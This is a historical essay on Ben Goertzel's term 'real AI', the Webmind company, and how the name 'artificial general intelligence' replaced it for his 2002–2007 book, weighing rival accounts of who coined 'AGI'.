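# "Real AI": Ben Goertzel's label for general machine intelligence before "AGI"

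## Goertzel, Webmind and the AI field around 2001

Around 2001, the American researcher Ben Goertzel and some of his colleagues used the term "real AI" for computer programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, and for the effort to build them. From 2002 his circle called the goal "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which has since become the usual term.

### From thinking machines to narrow AI

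Goertzel's use of "real" was a criticism of the rest of the field. AI research had begun in the 1950s with very broad ambitions. In the founding proposal, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, the computer scientist John McCarthy granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But he thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) cites this forecast as an example of the standards the pioneers set themselves and failed to meet.

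Pei Wang, an AI researcher who worked with Goertzel, writes in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that the early projects aimed at human-comparable intelligence all failed. He says mainstream AI moved during the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions for problems in single domains, partly because researchers had come to see how hard the original problem was. In Wang's view, this left a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. Wang is an advocate of the older goal, so his history gives one side's view, but Goertzel's career fits its dates. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in a 2013 interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics because the AI then popular in computer science departments had little to do with what he wanted to build.

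Goertzel called specialised work "narrow AI", meaning software built to solve one kind of problem. The best-known example at the time was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) contrasted "real AI" with narrow programs for chess and medical diagnosis, describing such a program as "capable in one narrow area and ignorant of the world at large".

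Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, dates the frustration with this kind of specialised work to the late 1990s and early 2000s. She describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. Her dates are later than Wang's, but the two accounts are compatible, since the specialisation was some twenty years old when Deep Blue defeated Kasparov and the match gave its critics a famous example.

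Specialists could reasonably argue that solving vision, language and planning separately was progress towards general intelligence. Goertzel partly agreed, but he objected that the best way to build one faculty alone is often very different from the best way to build it inside a system where all the faculties depend on one another. His own team had met this problem with language. They got acceptable results for some purposes from databases of grammatical rules that linguists had written by hand, but he thought a general system could use such rules only if it could also revise them through its own learning. The argument is plausible, but it rested on design work for a system that did not yet run properly.

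To explain why so few people were working on general intelligence, Goertzel cited Peter Voss, whom he introduced as a freelance AI theorist. Voss reckoned that 80% of people in AI did not really want to work on it. Of those who did, 80% ended up on other things because of the biases of journals and grant-giving bodies. Of the remainder, 80% started from wrong ideas, and nearly all of the rest lacked the resources to carry out their plans. By these figures, 4% of the field was working on general intelligence, and 0.8% was doing so from ideas Voss considered sound. The repeated 80% shows that these were figures of speech and not survey results. Still, the second step is evidence that people in this circle in 2001 blamed the field's incentives as well as researchers' lack of interest.

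### The company

Goertzel got around those incentives by starting a company. He was a research fellow at the University of Western Australia in Perth in late 1996 when Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street market analyst, found his writing on the web about a "global brain", an intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. He moved back to the United States in early 1997 to work with her, and that year they founded a company in New York, first called Intelligenesis and later Webmind. The journalist John Rogers dates the founding to early 1997, but by Goertzel's own count of three and a half years from founding to collapse, it was in the autumn. Seed money came only in early 1998, from Pazer's family.

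Webmind aimed to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program", as Goertzel (2001) put it in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a memoir he wrote the week after the company closed. The company's central project was the Webmind AI Engine. It drew on Goertzel's theory that a mind consists of a great many small agents that act partly on their own, recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. The engineers grouped these agents into modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and goals and feelings. One set of processes would pick up loose associations to guide the reasoning module. Another would generate new concepts by trial and selection, which the reasoning module would evaluate. Once the whole system worked, the staff planned to teach it much like a small child, by interacting with it in a simple simulated world of files and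 data.

Webmind was founded to build a thinking machine, but that work earned no money while it was unfinished, so the company also developed narrow AI products. The Market Predictor forecast financial markets from news reports and price data, and the Classification System sorted documents into categories. Neither ran on the full AI Engine. The team found it could build a simpler market predictor without the engine's overhead, and the classifier used only pieces of the engine's code.

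In April 2001, Goertzel put the AI team's peak size at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents. The Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that he and other former staff set up after the closure, put it at 45. The difference may reflect different ideas of who counted as AI staff. The whole company had 130 employees at one point, 60 of them in Belo Horizonte, Brazil.

By the start of 2001 the engineers had version 0.5 of the engine running, with all the modules working together across many machines for the first time. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to begin teaching it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings that the team could tune only by running experiments, and it was too slow for those as well. Goertzel considered the engine about three-quarters finished, but his estimate deserves some caution because he was one of its developers and had not yet been able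 to test its learning.

Webmind ran out of money when an overseas media company withdrew from a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, during the collapse in technology shares, and a large part of a replacement funding round then fell through. The company closed on 2 April 2001, according to the note at the start of Goertzel's memoir. Elsewhere he put the closure in late March, and the institute dated it to 1 April.

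The institute hoped to raise $500,000 by the end of that August. The money would support Goertzel and Wang, along with twelve engineers and AI scientists in Belo Horizonte, for a year. Goertzel was also looking for investors in a new business that would analyse gene and protein data. In a June 2001 appeal in *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) explained that he was concentrating on the business because his first inquiries suggested it would be much easier to fund than pure research. He planned to use its profits to fund real AI later.

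### The people and how they knew one another

Three of the people who matter to the change of name had worked for Goertzel at Webmind.

Wang was the company's first paid employee and its director of research. He brought his own half-finished thinking machine, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), and the team built many ideas from NARS into the AI Engine.

In the summer of 1998, Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old university student in Belo Horizonte, answered an online job advertisement and offered to work unpaid for a month to prove himself. He built up the Brazilian office, which rewrote the core of the engine in 1999 and 2000, and became vice-president of AI development. He and Goertzel later edited the book that made "AGI" known.

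Shane Legg, now much better known as a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, worked at Webmind in New York in the late 1990s. Goertzel later asked him and other friends for a better title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel describes Legg as a researcher "who had worked for me previously".

Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky were from outside the company. In December 2001, Voss announced his own company in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss 2001). It would develop a "general intelligence software engine", and he asked for staff, partners and investors. He later told Camille Morhardt in an interview that he had come across a few other people who wanted to pursue the original dream of building thinking machines. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was particularly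 concerned with "Friendly AI", the problem of making a machine that is more intelligent than people and also good for them.

These two knew Goertzel partly through mailing lists, including SL4, whose members discussed superhuman AI and its consequences, and the Extropians list, which served a broader community of technological optimists. On 1 October 2000 somebody on SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. He replied that he had no big concerns about AI turning evil from motives of its own and worried more about evil people using it. The next day Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded the answer to the Extropians list, where people were arguing about the institute's plans.

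Later that month Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had traded comments on Friendly AI. They were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read more of the other's work, which for Yudkowsky meant the newly released documents on Webmind's design. They already disagreed about how quickly an AI would grow more intelligent. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel expected this to happen slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely, and he hoped at least to persuade Goertzel to design for that possibility.

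By the end of 2000 they had agreed that the goal made sense, and were reading each other's designs and arguing about details. Goertzel could also use his own vocabulary with this audience. In his June 2001 appeal, which went to both lists, he used "real AI" repeatedly without defining it. In 2013 he remembered "real AI" as a term he had used privately before "AGI", but by 2001 he had put it in a published essay and in the name of a nonprofit that was asking strangers for donations. "Privately" is perhaps fair in a looser sense, because the people who heard the phrase were mostly employees, investors and fellow futurists, and few of them reviewed papers for AI journals.

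### Ambition and reputation

The subject was more awkward among academic researchers. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he did not think of building a community around real AI until about 2002, because before then "it just seemed hopeless". He then began to feel, for reasons he found hard to pin down, that the world was ready for a change of attitude. He wanted to encourage such research in general, but a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his own projects.

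He also recalled that many AI researchers had such ambitions, and in some cases actual projects, but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He fully realised this only in 2006, at a workshop he helped organise in Bethesda, Maryland, which by Wang's account drew around 40 researchers. Attendees of a workshop on general intelligence are hardly a fair sample of the AI field, and Goertzel was recalling private conversations from seven years earlier, so his recollection cannot show how common the secrecy was. It does agree with other testimony: Voss had complained about journals and funders in 2001, and Wang writes that even in the middle of the decade "human-level AI" and similar phrases were only becoming "less taboo".

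Senior researchers could evidently discuss the subject in print despite the taboo. Muehlhauser pointed out in the same interview that McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and other established figures had published articles on human-level AI, meaning AI that matches human ability. The risk was presumably greater for people who still needed grants and publications, though Goertzel did not draw that distinction.

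For a while, the same rules did not apply in business. During the internet boom Goertzel talked openly about building a thinking machine, and an article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in enough money from wealthy readers to keep the company going for another six months. By April 2001 he thought a plan like his "would get you laughed out of any conversation with any serious businessperson".

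His date of 2002 for the change of heart is probably a little late, since Wang dates the start of work on the book to 2001, the year Webmind failed. Goertzel remembered having to dig around to find enough researchers who were doing relevant work and were willing to appear in a volume on general intelligence.

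## What "real AI" meant and which projects counted

Goertzel's definition of real AI determined which researchers belonged in such a volume. He gave his fullest definition in his April 2001 essay on the Webmind AI Engine, where he described real AI as creating programs with "general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, integrated cognition, perception and action". He did not define each of these terms, but the design he then described makes his meaning fairly clear.

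### The parts of the definition

Goertzel used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to pursue many kinds of goal, including in fields new to the program. He expected version 1.0 of the engine to talk with people in simple English, learn their preferences and find information to suit them, forecast economic and political data, and write up its own conclusions. It would also exchange knowledge with other copies of itself in a formal language called KNOW, report on its state, and adjust its own settings.

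Self-awareness meant that the program would have a working model of itself. In Goertzel's theory, some of the agents that make up a mind recognise the whole mind as a pattern, and he called these agents its "self". A mind that knew its own strengths and weaknesses would be better at deciding what information to look for. He had already argued in his book *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) that true artificial intelligence was impossible without "artificial selfhood".

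Goertzel tried to keep his definition of real AI separate from the question of whether a machine can feel anything. He used the term "structured consciousness" for the machinery of inference, choice and self-observation, and he believed that experiments could show whether his design for it was useful. He also believed that raw experience is present in everything, so the engine would get it "for free". He admitted that no experiment could test this second idea and expected many readers to reject it, but they could still accept his definition.

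An autonomous program would have goals of its own. The engine would start with a few basic ones, such as making its users happy and creating new information, then generate further goals and look for actions that served them. Its independence was limited, because the staff chose the starting goals and planned to keep changing by hand what counted as happiness for the system as it matured. At first, one source of happiness would be a user clicking a reward button.

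Webmind differed from ordinary AI research mainly in being "integrated." All the engine's modules would work on one shared network, whose nodes stood for things like concepts and texts and whose links stood for the relations between them. Goertzel thought a language or vision module, however good, was not intelligent, because it did one job and needed a special kind of input. He believed intelligence would appear only when the modules formed a whole that nobody could understand by studying each module separately.

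A real AI could perceive and act without a body. The young Webmind would perceive files, directories and web addresses, and act through several dozen file operations. Some critics thought this world was too poor for a mind to grow up in. Goertzel replied that they were being anthropomorphic, but conceded that the team might have to add eyes and ears.

### Behaviour or a kind of mind

The essay also gives a working definition of intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". Goertzel pointed out that this definition is purely behavioural. It requires no particular structure or experience, which he thought was correct because how a system achieves its goals "under the hood is another story".

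This does not fit easily with the first definition, because self-awareness and integrated cognition are internal to a program. A program with no model of itself could in principle achieve many kinds of complex goals, which would make it intelligent by the second definition but not a real AI by the first. Goertzel used both definitions, but when discussing his competitors, he explained "creating a real AI" entirely in terms of complex goals and environments, adding only that the program had to work reasonably fast and with limited computing power.

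He did have a way of connecting the two, which he took partly from Wang. Wang understood intelligence as working and adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his account, an intelligent system must:

- have limited memory and processing power
- handle tasks that can arrive at any time and have deadlines
- make guesses when it cannot reach a certain conclusion
- accept new knowledge whatever its relation to the old
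- reorganise itself in the light of experience

Goertzel thought any physical system able to achieve complex goals in complex environments would need four of these five features. He left out the fourth without saying why. He also guessed that by 2050 science would have laws stating which structures and processes every sufficiently intelligent system must have.

If he was right, any program that behaved intelligently enough would also have the right kind of mind, and the two definitions would cover the same programs. This was a conjecture. Goertzel thought the part about Wang's features might be provable mathematically, but his team had not tried to prove it. Such a proof would not have covered self-awareness, which is not on Wang's list.

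The word "complex" poses a smaller difficulty, because chess is complex by most standards and Deep Blue was very good at it. Later in the essay, Goertzel added that the system must achieve "a variety of complex goals", which rules Deep Blue out. He accepted that it was a subjective decision whether the engine's own list of goals was complex enough to call it "intelligent".

Neither definition mentions human ability. Goertzel expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better than people in many particular domains, and he called this version "the world's first real AI". He thought a version that could compete with humans might follow within a couple of years, and one dramatically smarter than humans a few years after that. The label therefore described a kind of system rather than a level of intelligence, and could apply to anything from a system well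 below human intelligence to a superintelligence.

He rejected the Turing test for a similar reason. The test counts a program as intelligent if it can pass for a person in a text conversation. Goertzel accepted the test as a theoretical argument that behaviour is what matters, but he saw no point in making a program without a human body pretend to be human. His own standard also relied on behaviour, since the system had to seem both intelligent and self-aware to most intelligent people, including computer scientists.

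A language-model agent of 2026 is a hard case for these definitions. It is a large language model that can use tools to search the web or run programs, and then act on the results. It easily satisfies the behavioural definition, since the same model can debug software, analyse data and explain a contract. It can also do much of what Goertzel wanted from version 1.0, in a richer environment than the one he planned for the young Webmind.

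The agent is harder to judge by the other definition. It has general intelligence by Goertzel's standard, and it combines perception, reasoning and action, although its long-term memory often sits in separate software. Its autonomy is more limited because, although it chooses its own intermediate steps, a user normally sets the task. Webmind would have kept its basic goals from one task to the next. On self-awareness, the agent can describe itself and some of its limits, but people disagree about how far these descriptions reflect a real model of itself and how far they imitate human writing. I would count it as a real AI by the behavioural definition and leave the question open on the other.

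### Goertzel's verdicts on other projects

"Real AI" referred to both the effort and the program, so a project could be working on real AI without having built a real AI. In 2001, none of the projects that counted, including Webmind, had built one.

He reviewed seven other projects. Three of them, he thought, had once aimed at real AI or something like it and had since given up:

- **Cyc**, led by Doug Lenat, set out to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic. Goertzel thought it had produced a fairly useful database and an ordinary reasoning program, but was no longer trying to build an autonomous, creative intelligence.
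- **Soar** came out of the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell's search for a unified theory of cognition. It treated thinking as problem-solving with a collection of rules of thumb. Goertzel found the software fascinating but called it "a disembodied problem-solving tool", with no real autonomy or understanding of itself.
- **The Connection Machine** was a computer with a large number of processors working in parallel, built by Danny Hillis's company Thinking Machines. Goertzel admired the hardware, but said that nobody there had made an equally serious effort to design a mind to run on it.

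Goertzel had much the same objection to the CAM-Brain Machine, which Hugo de Garis and Katsunori Shimohara had begun developing in Japan. They used chips with reconfigurable circuits to evolve neural networks. Goertzel saw no clear account of how this would lead to intelligence, though he thought Webmind might be able to use the machine as a component.

He was more generous to Cog, Rodney Brooks's robot project at MIT, accepting that it aimed at real AI in the long run. Its builders wanted to get animal-like perception and action working first, then move gradually to cognition. Goertzel thought this might succeed, "but only after decades". He also described a small Israeli company, Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, as a direct competitor because it was trying to build a program that could hold a conversation. He complained that it concentrated on learning the statistics of language and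 neglected deeper thought.

Goertzel considered Japan's Fifth Generation computer-building project the only significant attempt to put all the pieces of a mind together. He blamed its failure on a pure engineering approach with no theory of the mind behind it. He thought the AI field had wrongly concluded from its failure that integration itself was a bad idea.

Goertzel seems to have based these verdicts on two requirements. The builders had to be aiming at a whole, autonomous mind, and they needed a theory of how its parts fitted together, detailed enough to turn into software. A good theory was not enough without the aim. In *Webmind*, a second version of the essay, Goertzel (2001) added that Cyc rested on "a very deep theory" of how to represent knowledge, but he still excluded it. Cog and the Israeli company had the right aim, so they counted as work on real AI, but he did not think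 either had a complete design. He did not require results, which favored Webmind, whose engine was still too slow to teach.

These are the opinions of a competitor, whose essay also mentioned that his team was looking for money. Goertzel wrote that there was "simply no evidence" of anyone else having a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. But demanding a comprehensive design in advance favours people who already have a theory of the whole mind over projects like Cog, whose builders hoped to reach cognition by getting simpler abilities to work first. The completeness of Goertzel's design was not much of an advantage if his theory was wrong.

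His verdict on Soar also looks a little harsh in retrospect. In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, he named Paul Rosenbloom, who came from a Soar background, as a major presence at the later AGI conferences. This suggests that some people with that background shared Goertzel's interests, though it doesn't show what the Soar project's goals were in 2001.

Wang's NARS is missing from the list, although it seems a better candidate than most of the projects on it. In his memoir of the company, Goertzel called NARS his second favourite AI system. He presumably left it out because Wang was on his team.

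### Two versions of Voss's estimate

Voss's three successive losses of 80%, which left 0.8% of the field working from sound ideas, come from the first version of the essay. The second version has four losses, with different reasons:

| Reason for dropping out | Share of the field left |
|---|---|
| 80% do not believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of specific skills and knowledge | 20% |
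| 80% of the rest think it impossible, either for ever or for a very long time | 4% |
| 80% of the rest work on specialised projects, for commercial reasons or because of academic politics | 0.8% |
| 80% of the rest have the wrong conceptual framework | 0.16% |

In a field of 10,000 people, that would leave 16, nearly all of them without the resources they needed. The 0.8% figure appears in both versions, but in the second it covers everyone working on general intelligence, including those with the wrong ideas.

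Both versions are dated April 2001, but the second is probably later, because in it Goertzel calls the system simply "Webmind", a name the Real AI Institute said it had adopted once the company no longer existed.

The change in the reasons matters more than the change in the total. In the first version, most AI researchers preferred specialised work, whereas in the second, most of them did not believe that general intelligence existed. If the second version was right, using the name "real AI" meant disagreeing with most of the field about what intelligence is, as well as criticising their choice of projects.

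### How public the label was

The Real AI Institute described real AI to potential donors in more demanding terms than Goertzel's essay did. It wanted a system with a sense of self and "its own goals, feelings and motivations" that would learn from its interactions with people and other programs. The essay's definition did not include feelings, although the engine's design had nodes to represent them. Many present-day agents would also have trouble meeting the requirement to learn from experience, because the underlying model usually stays the same while they work.

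The institute also said that "a real AI is not its commercial application", comparing a system that did work for a business to a person with a job. It thought no company should own real AI, though it was willing to develop commercial uses with firms. It reported that its programmers had rebuilt about a third of the old engine's core in two months, and it expected to put a first "baby Webmind" on its website by the end of March 2002 if it could pay its staff.

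The fundraising was public but fairly improvised. On its donations page, the Real AI Institute asked supporters to post cheques to an address in Jersey City because it could not yet take money electronically. It had incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit but was still doing the paperwork to make donations tax-deductible. At one point the page uses the name "Webmind Research Institute" instead. If that was an earlier name, the founders had decided "Real AI" was a better name to show donors.

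Goertzel was also using the phrase under his own name. His memoir has a section called "Pushing toward Real AI", and by late June he had posted a link to it on SL4. His 2013 remark about using the term privately is from a passage about his student years, so it may be accurate for the 1980s.

Goertzel never completely settled on one wording. In 1997 he wrote of "true artificial intelligence", and in the 2001 essay he still switched between "real AI" and "true AI", using the latter for the goal that Cyc and Hillis had abandoned. "Real" seems to have started as an ordinary adjective and gradually become part of a label.

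There is less evidence that the label spread beyond Goertzel and his former staff. On SL4, he seems to have been its main user. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, and Yudkowsky, in a message to the Extropians that November, used the words "Real AI" only in the title of Goertzel's forthcoming book. Voss called the subject itself "artificial general intelligence".

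## How "AGI" replaced "Real AI" in the book's title

As Goertzel usually tells it, he asked his friends for a better book title than "Real AI", Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the editors used it. Documents from 2002 show that the change was slower, and that the title included both names for at least part of that year.

### Both names in one title

According to Wang, the editors began compiling the book in 2001. The earliest known document with a full title is from 21 April 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, announced a draft of his chapter and wrote that it would appear in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel and Pennachin shortened this to its last three words, "Artificial General Intelligence", for the final title.

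Neither Goertzel nor Legg mentions the subtitle when he tells the story, which makes it harder to say what Legg suggested and when. Somebody had come up with the phrase by April 2002. Legg may have offered it as a replacement title, and the editors may at first have used it only to explain the title they already had. Goertzel has said that he never loved the new name, which could explain some hesitation. Alternatively, the phrase may have been in the subtitle from the start, and Legg may have proposed dropping the words in front of it. An early suggestion seems likelier, because both men remember Legg supplying the phrase itself.

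Goertzel started using "AGI" before he changed the book's title. On 20 May 2002, a month after Yudkowsky's announcement, he drew up a list of questions for comparing approaches to "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002). He called Novamente, the system he and Pennachin were building after Webmind, an "AGI design", and hoped to get answers from other "AGI designers" too.

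Voss's chapter went online on 22 August 2002, and the summary above it still called the book "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". But Voss used "AGI" in the chapter's title and throughout the text, including in the plural. He put "artificial general intelligence" in quotation marks when it first appeared in the text, as people often do with a new term. He also complained that when he explained the idea to "the uninitiated", they often replied that surely everyone in AI was working on general intelligence. He had evidently been trying the phrase out in conversation and had needed to explain it.

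Not all the contributors adopted "AGI" at once. In the abstract of his April draft, Yudkowsky wrote of "general intelligence as a discipline" and used "artificial general intelligence" only when naming the book.

The last known citation under the old title is also Yudkowsky's. A member of the Extropians list had asked whether his "Levels" was a book or a paper. On 7 November 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *The nature of academia* that it was a preprint of a chapter in "Real AI", and he gave the book the same subtitle as before.

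This is weak evidence that the editors were still using that title in November, because Yudkowsky may have repeated his citation from the spring. His title page is good evidence only of what he knew when he wrote it. A copy of his chapter archived in April 2009 still described it as due to appear in "Real AI", more than two years after the book had come out under a different title.

The first known citation of the book under its new title is in computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's preprint *The New AI* (2003), dated January 2003 and posted online on 10 February. The preprint lists a chapter he had submitted in 2002 to a book called "Artificial General Intelligence", which he expected to be published in 2003.

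The editors therefore probably settled on the new title between late August 2002 and January 2003. In 2002, Goertzel was already describing "Real AI" as a title he had proposed and others had found too confrontational, so the editors most likely decided before the end of that year. He later remembered deciding "fairly soon" that Legg's suggestion was the best he had. If Legg made it before the April announcement, the editors took at least four months to adopt it as the sole title.

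### Who proposed "AGI"

Goertzel's 2002 account is the earliest and probably the best. He credited Legg with formulating the term, or at least with introducing it to him, during the search for a title. He wrote this within about a year of the event. He also had little to gain from naming Legg, a former employee who was near the start of a doctorate and had not yet co-founded DeepMind, and "AGI" was still just a phrase in the title of an unpublished book.

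Goertzel credited Legg with the term "AGI" again in August 2011, when he wrote that he had "sort of" commissioned it but had not coined it, and in 2013, when he told Muehlhauser that Legg had proposed it by email.

By 2020 Goertzel was less sure who had suggested "AGI". In AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, a clip from his interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), he said he thought either Legg or Voss had suggested it during a private email discussion. He added that both might believe they had invented the term.

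The later doubt should carry little weight against the earlier statements. Goertzel remembers the outline of this period well but is unreliable on details. In 2011 he placed his first meeting with Mark Gubrud, an earlier user of the term, at the second AGI conference "in 2010". Two years later he gave the year as 2009, which must be right, since the conferences began in 2008 and took place every year. He has also twice given the wrong year for his own book's publication.

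According to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post, Voss wrote in February 2017 that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. He later told Intel's podcast, InTechnology, that the three had tried different ideas for the book's title and settled on "AGI" in 2002.

Voss's account of how they *chose* the name is compatible with Goertzel's, since Legg could have suggested it and the three could then have agreed on it. But Voss made a larger claim in the same interview when he said that he had "coined" the term with two other people. His list of three is also doubtful, because it leaves out Pennachin, who was one of the book's two editors, and Wang, who by Goertzel's account proposed a name of his own.

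Voss has an obvious interest here because he runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and the interviewer introduced him as one of the people who had helped to coin the word. But his chapter is among the earliest documents to use "AGI" throughout, so he was certainly close to the event. Goertzel's list of questions is three months older than the chapter.

Legg has said the suggestion was his. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he recalled that Goertzel wanted to write a book about the old vision of thinking machines but did not know what to call the subject. Legg said he told Goertzel that if generality was the point, they should put "general" in the name.

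His job title is chief AGI scientist, so he has at least as much reason as Voss to want the credit, and he was speaking more than twenty years after the event. But his version is more credible than Voss's because it agrees with what Goertzel said in 2002, before the credit mattered much to anyone.

Legg added that he had meant the term as the name of a field of study, but that people began using it online and were soon asking when "AGI" would arrive, as if it were a thing somebody would build. The dated documents partly support his account. "New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence" does sound like the name of a subject. But Goertzel was writing about a "would-be AGI system" by May 2002, and Voss about "AGIs" by August. The meaning changed within a few months at most, and these two contributors to the book were among the first to use the term in its new sense.

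Legg most likely proposed the term to Goertzel, and Voss probably took part in the discussion that followed. A qualification Goertzel made in 2002 leaves open whether Legg thought of the term himself or picked it up from someone else. The emails might settle the question, but they were private.

### Gubrud's paper of 1997

None of these people was the first to use the phrase. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a poster for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He argued that machines able to build things molecule by molecule, and to copy themselves, could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He thought advanced AI could have much the same effect without such machines, because it would remove the need for people in factories and armies. If both arrived together, he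 wrote, the danger would come with "breathtaking swiftness".

The full paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, includes a definition. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant AI systems that:

- rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed
- can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge
- can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence

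His examples included running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

Gubrud's definition differs considerably from Goertzel's "real AI", which needed a self and goals of its own but not human ability. Gubrud required a system to at least match the human brain, but not to have an inner life. He worried about a war machine that would carry out orders "without delay or resistance", which is close to the opposite of autonomy. His definition is closer than Goertzel's to how many people now use "AGI", and Legg remarked in 2025 that it had a similar flavour to his own definition.

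Goertzel told Muehlhauser that Gubrud had used the term "in passing". That is partly fair, because the paper is about weapons and treaties, but it understates Gubrud's use of the phrase, which he put in his abstract and defined. Still, Gubrud does not seem to have been trying to establish a name. He always spelled the phrase out, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI", apparently to mean the same thing.

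Gubrud therefore deserves credit for the earliest known use. That does not mean he named the field, because the researchers who adopted the name seem to have got it elsewhere. Legg says that none of them knew of Gubrud's paper. He can vouch only for himself, but Goertzel also remembers hearing about it years later, and Gubrud was writing for people interested in nanotechnology and arms control.

Two people could plausibly have arrived at the phrase separately. "General intelligence" was an established term in psychology, and Voss had already used it to advertise his company in 2001. Naming the machine version only required adding "artificial". Goertzel called the term obvious in hindsight and joked that he was waiting for some Russian to turn up who had published it in 1953.

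The phrase is easy to invent independently, so Gubrud's earlier use of it is weak evidence of influence. The name spread because Goertzel and his colleagues kept using it, first in drafts and on mailing lists, then for a workshop, a book and a series of conferences. Gubrud's paper led to nothing similar, and he first met Goertzel at one of those conferences, twelve years after writing it.

### 2005, 2006 or 2007

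Springer, the book's publisher, lists publication dates of 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and 17 January 2007 for the electronic edition, with a copyright date of 2007. Wang's "2006" is therefore correct for the printed book, while most citations use the copyright year, 2007. A paperback came out in February 2010.

Goertzel and Voss both dated the book to 2005 from memory, Goertzel in 2011 and again in 2020, and Voss to InTechnology with an "I think". Springer's dates rule out 2005 as the year of publication. It may have been a planned date that slipped, since Schmidhuber had expected the book as early as 2003. The shared mistake is a reason for some caution where their accounts agree, because Goertzel and Voss have known each other for decades and may have picked up parts of the story from one another.

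Because of the delay, "AGI" was in use well before the book that was supposed to introduce it came out. In the opening pages, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had no name before and that "in this book we christen it" AGI. That would have been reasonable in 2002 or 2003, when they probably drafted it. By the time the book went on sale, Goertzel had been writing "AGI" for four and a half years, and the Bethesda workshop had already been held under that name. The sentence also omits the earlier name, "real AI".

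## Why the name was dropped, and whether "AGI" did better

Goertzel has given two reasons for dropping "Real AI". In 2002 he said the name was likely to offend people. By 2013 he was also saying it was inaccurate, because narrow AI is real AI too.

### Tact and accuracy

Goertzel gave the strategic reason in a message to the AGI mailing list, replying to a sceptic called David Noziglia. He probably wrote it on 2 October 2002 or soon afterwards. The message includes an Amazon link containing a number that, read as a computer timestamp, falls on that day, and Goertzel gives his age as 35, which he was until December.

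Others had found "Real AI" too confrontational, and Goertzel wrote that a milder name would be worthwhile if it helped funders and journal editors to take the work seriously. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Calling general systems "real AI" implies that the rest of the field is not doing AI.
2. Nearly everyone in the field belongs to that rest.
3. Those people edit the journals and advise the funders.
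4. They are less likely to support work whose name insults theirs.
5. A milder name would therefore bring in more money and publications.

He stated little more than the conclusion, so the steps are a reconstruction. The fourth is the most doubtful, because the name may not have been what put people off. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their volume, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated the goal itself like a perpetual motion machine, and a new name could do little about that.

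Nothing in the strategic argument requires the old name to be wrong. Somebody who thought Deep Blue was not AI at all could still accept it. The conceptual argument is different:

1. As a name for general systems, "real AI" implies that narrow programs are not real AI.
2. Narrow programs are real AI.
3. The name is therefore misleading.

Goertzel told Muehlhauser in 2013 that the title was "too edgy" because narrow AI is also real AI "in its own sense". In a 2020 AI Podcast Clips interview, he added that he had been doing narrow AI at the time, such as applying machine learning to genetic data, and that this was "really AI", only of a different kind.

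This second argument hardly appears in 2002. Goertzel mentioned his own narrow work to Noziglia only to stress how different it was from his work on AGI. The book's introduction still refers to the problem of "creating real AI" and describes Cyc as an attempt at "true AI". Tact was probably the main reason at the time, although Noziglia had accused Goertzel of seeking respectability, so his answer would naturally have dwelt on that.

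The conceptual argument is correct if "AI" means the field's original goal, because a chess program is at best a by-product of pursuing that goal. But by 2001 most people used "AI" to mean what AI researchers actually do, and Deep Blue is a very good example of that. This made "real AI" a confusing name for anyone who had not already heard Goertzel's complaint.

### The rejected alternatives

Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel wanted to name. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a needlessly rude word for existing programs such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. Kurzweil avoided "weak" by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but they also objected that those two words are not opposites.

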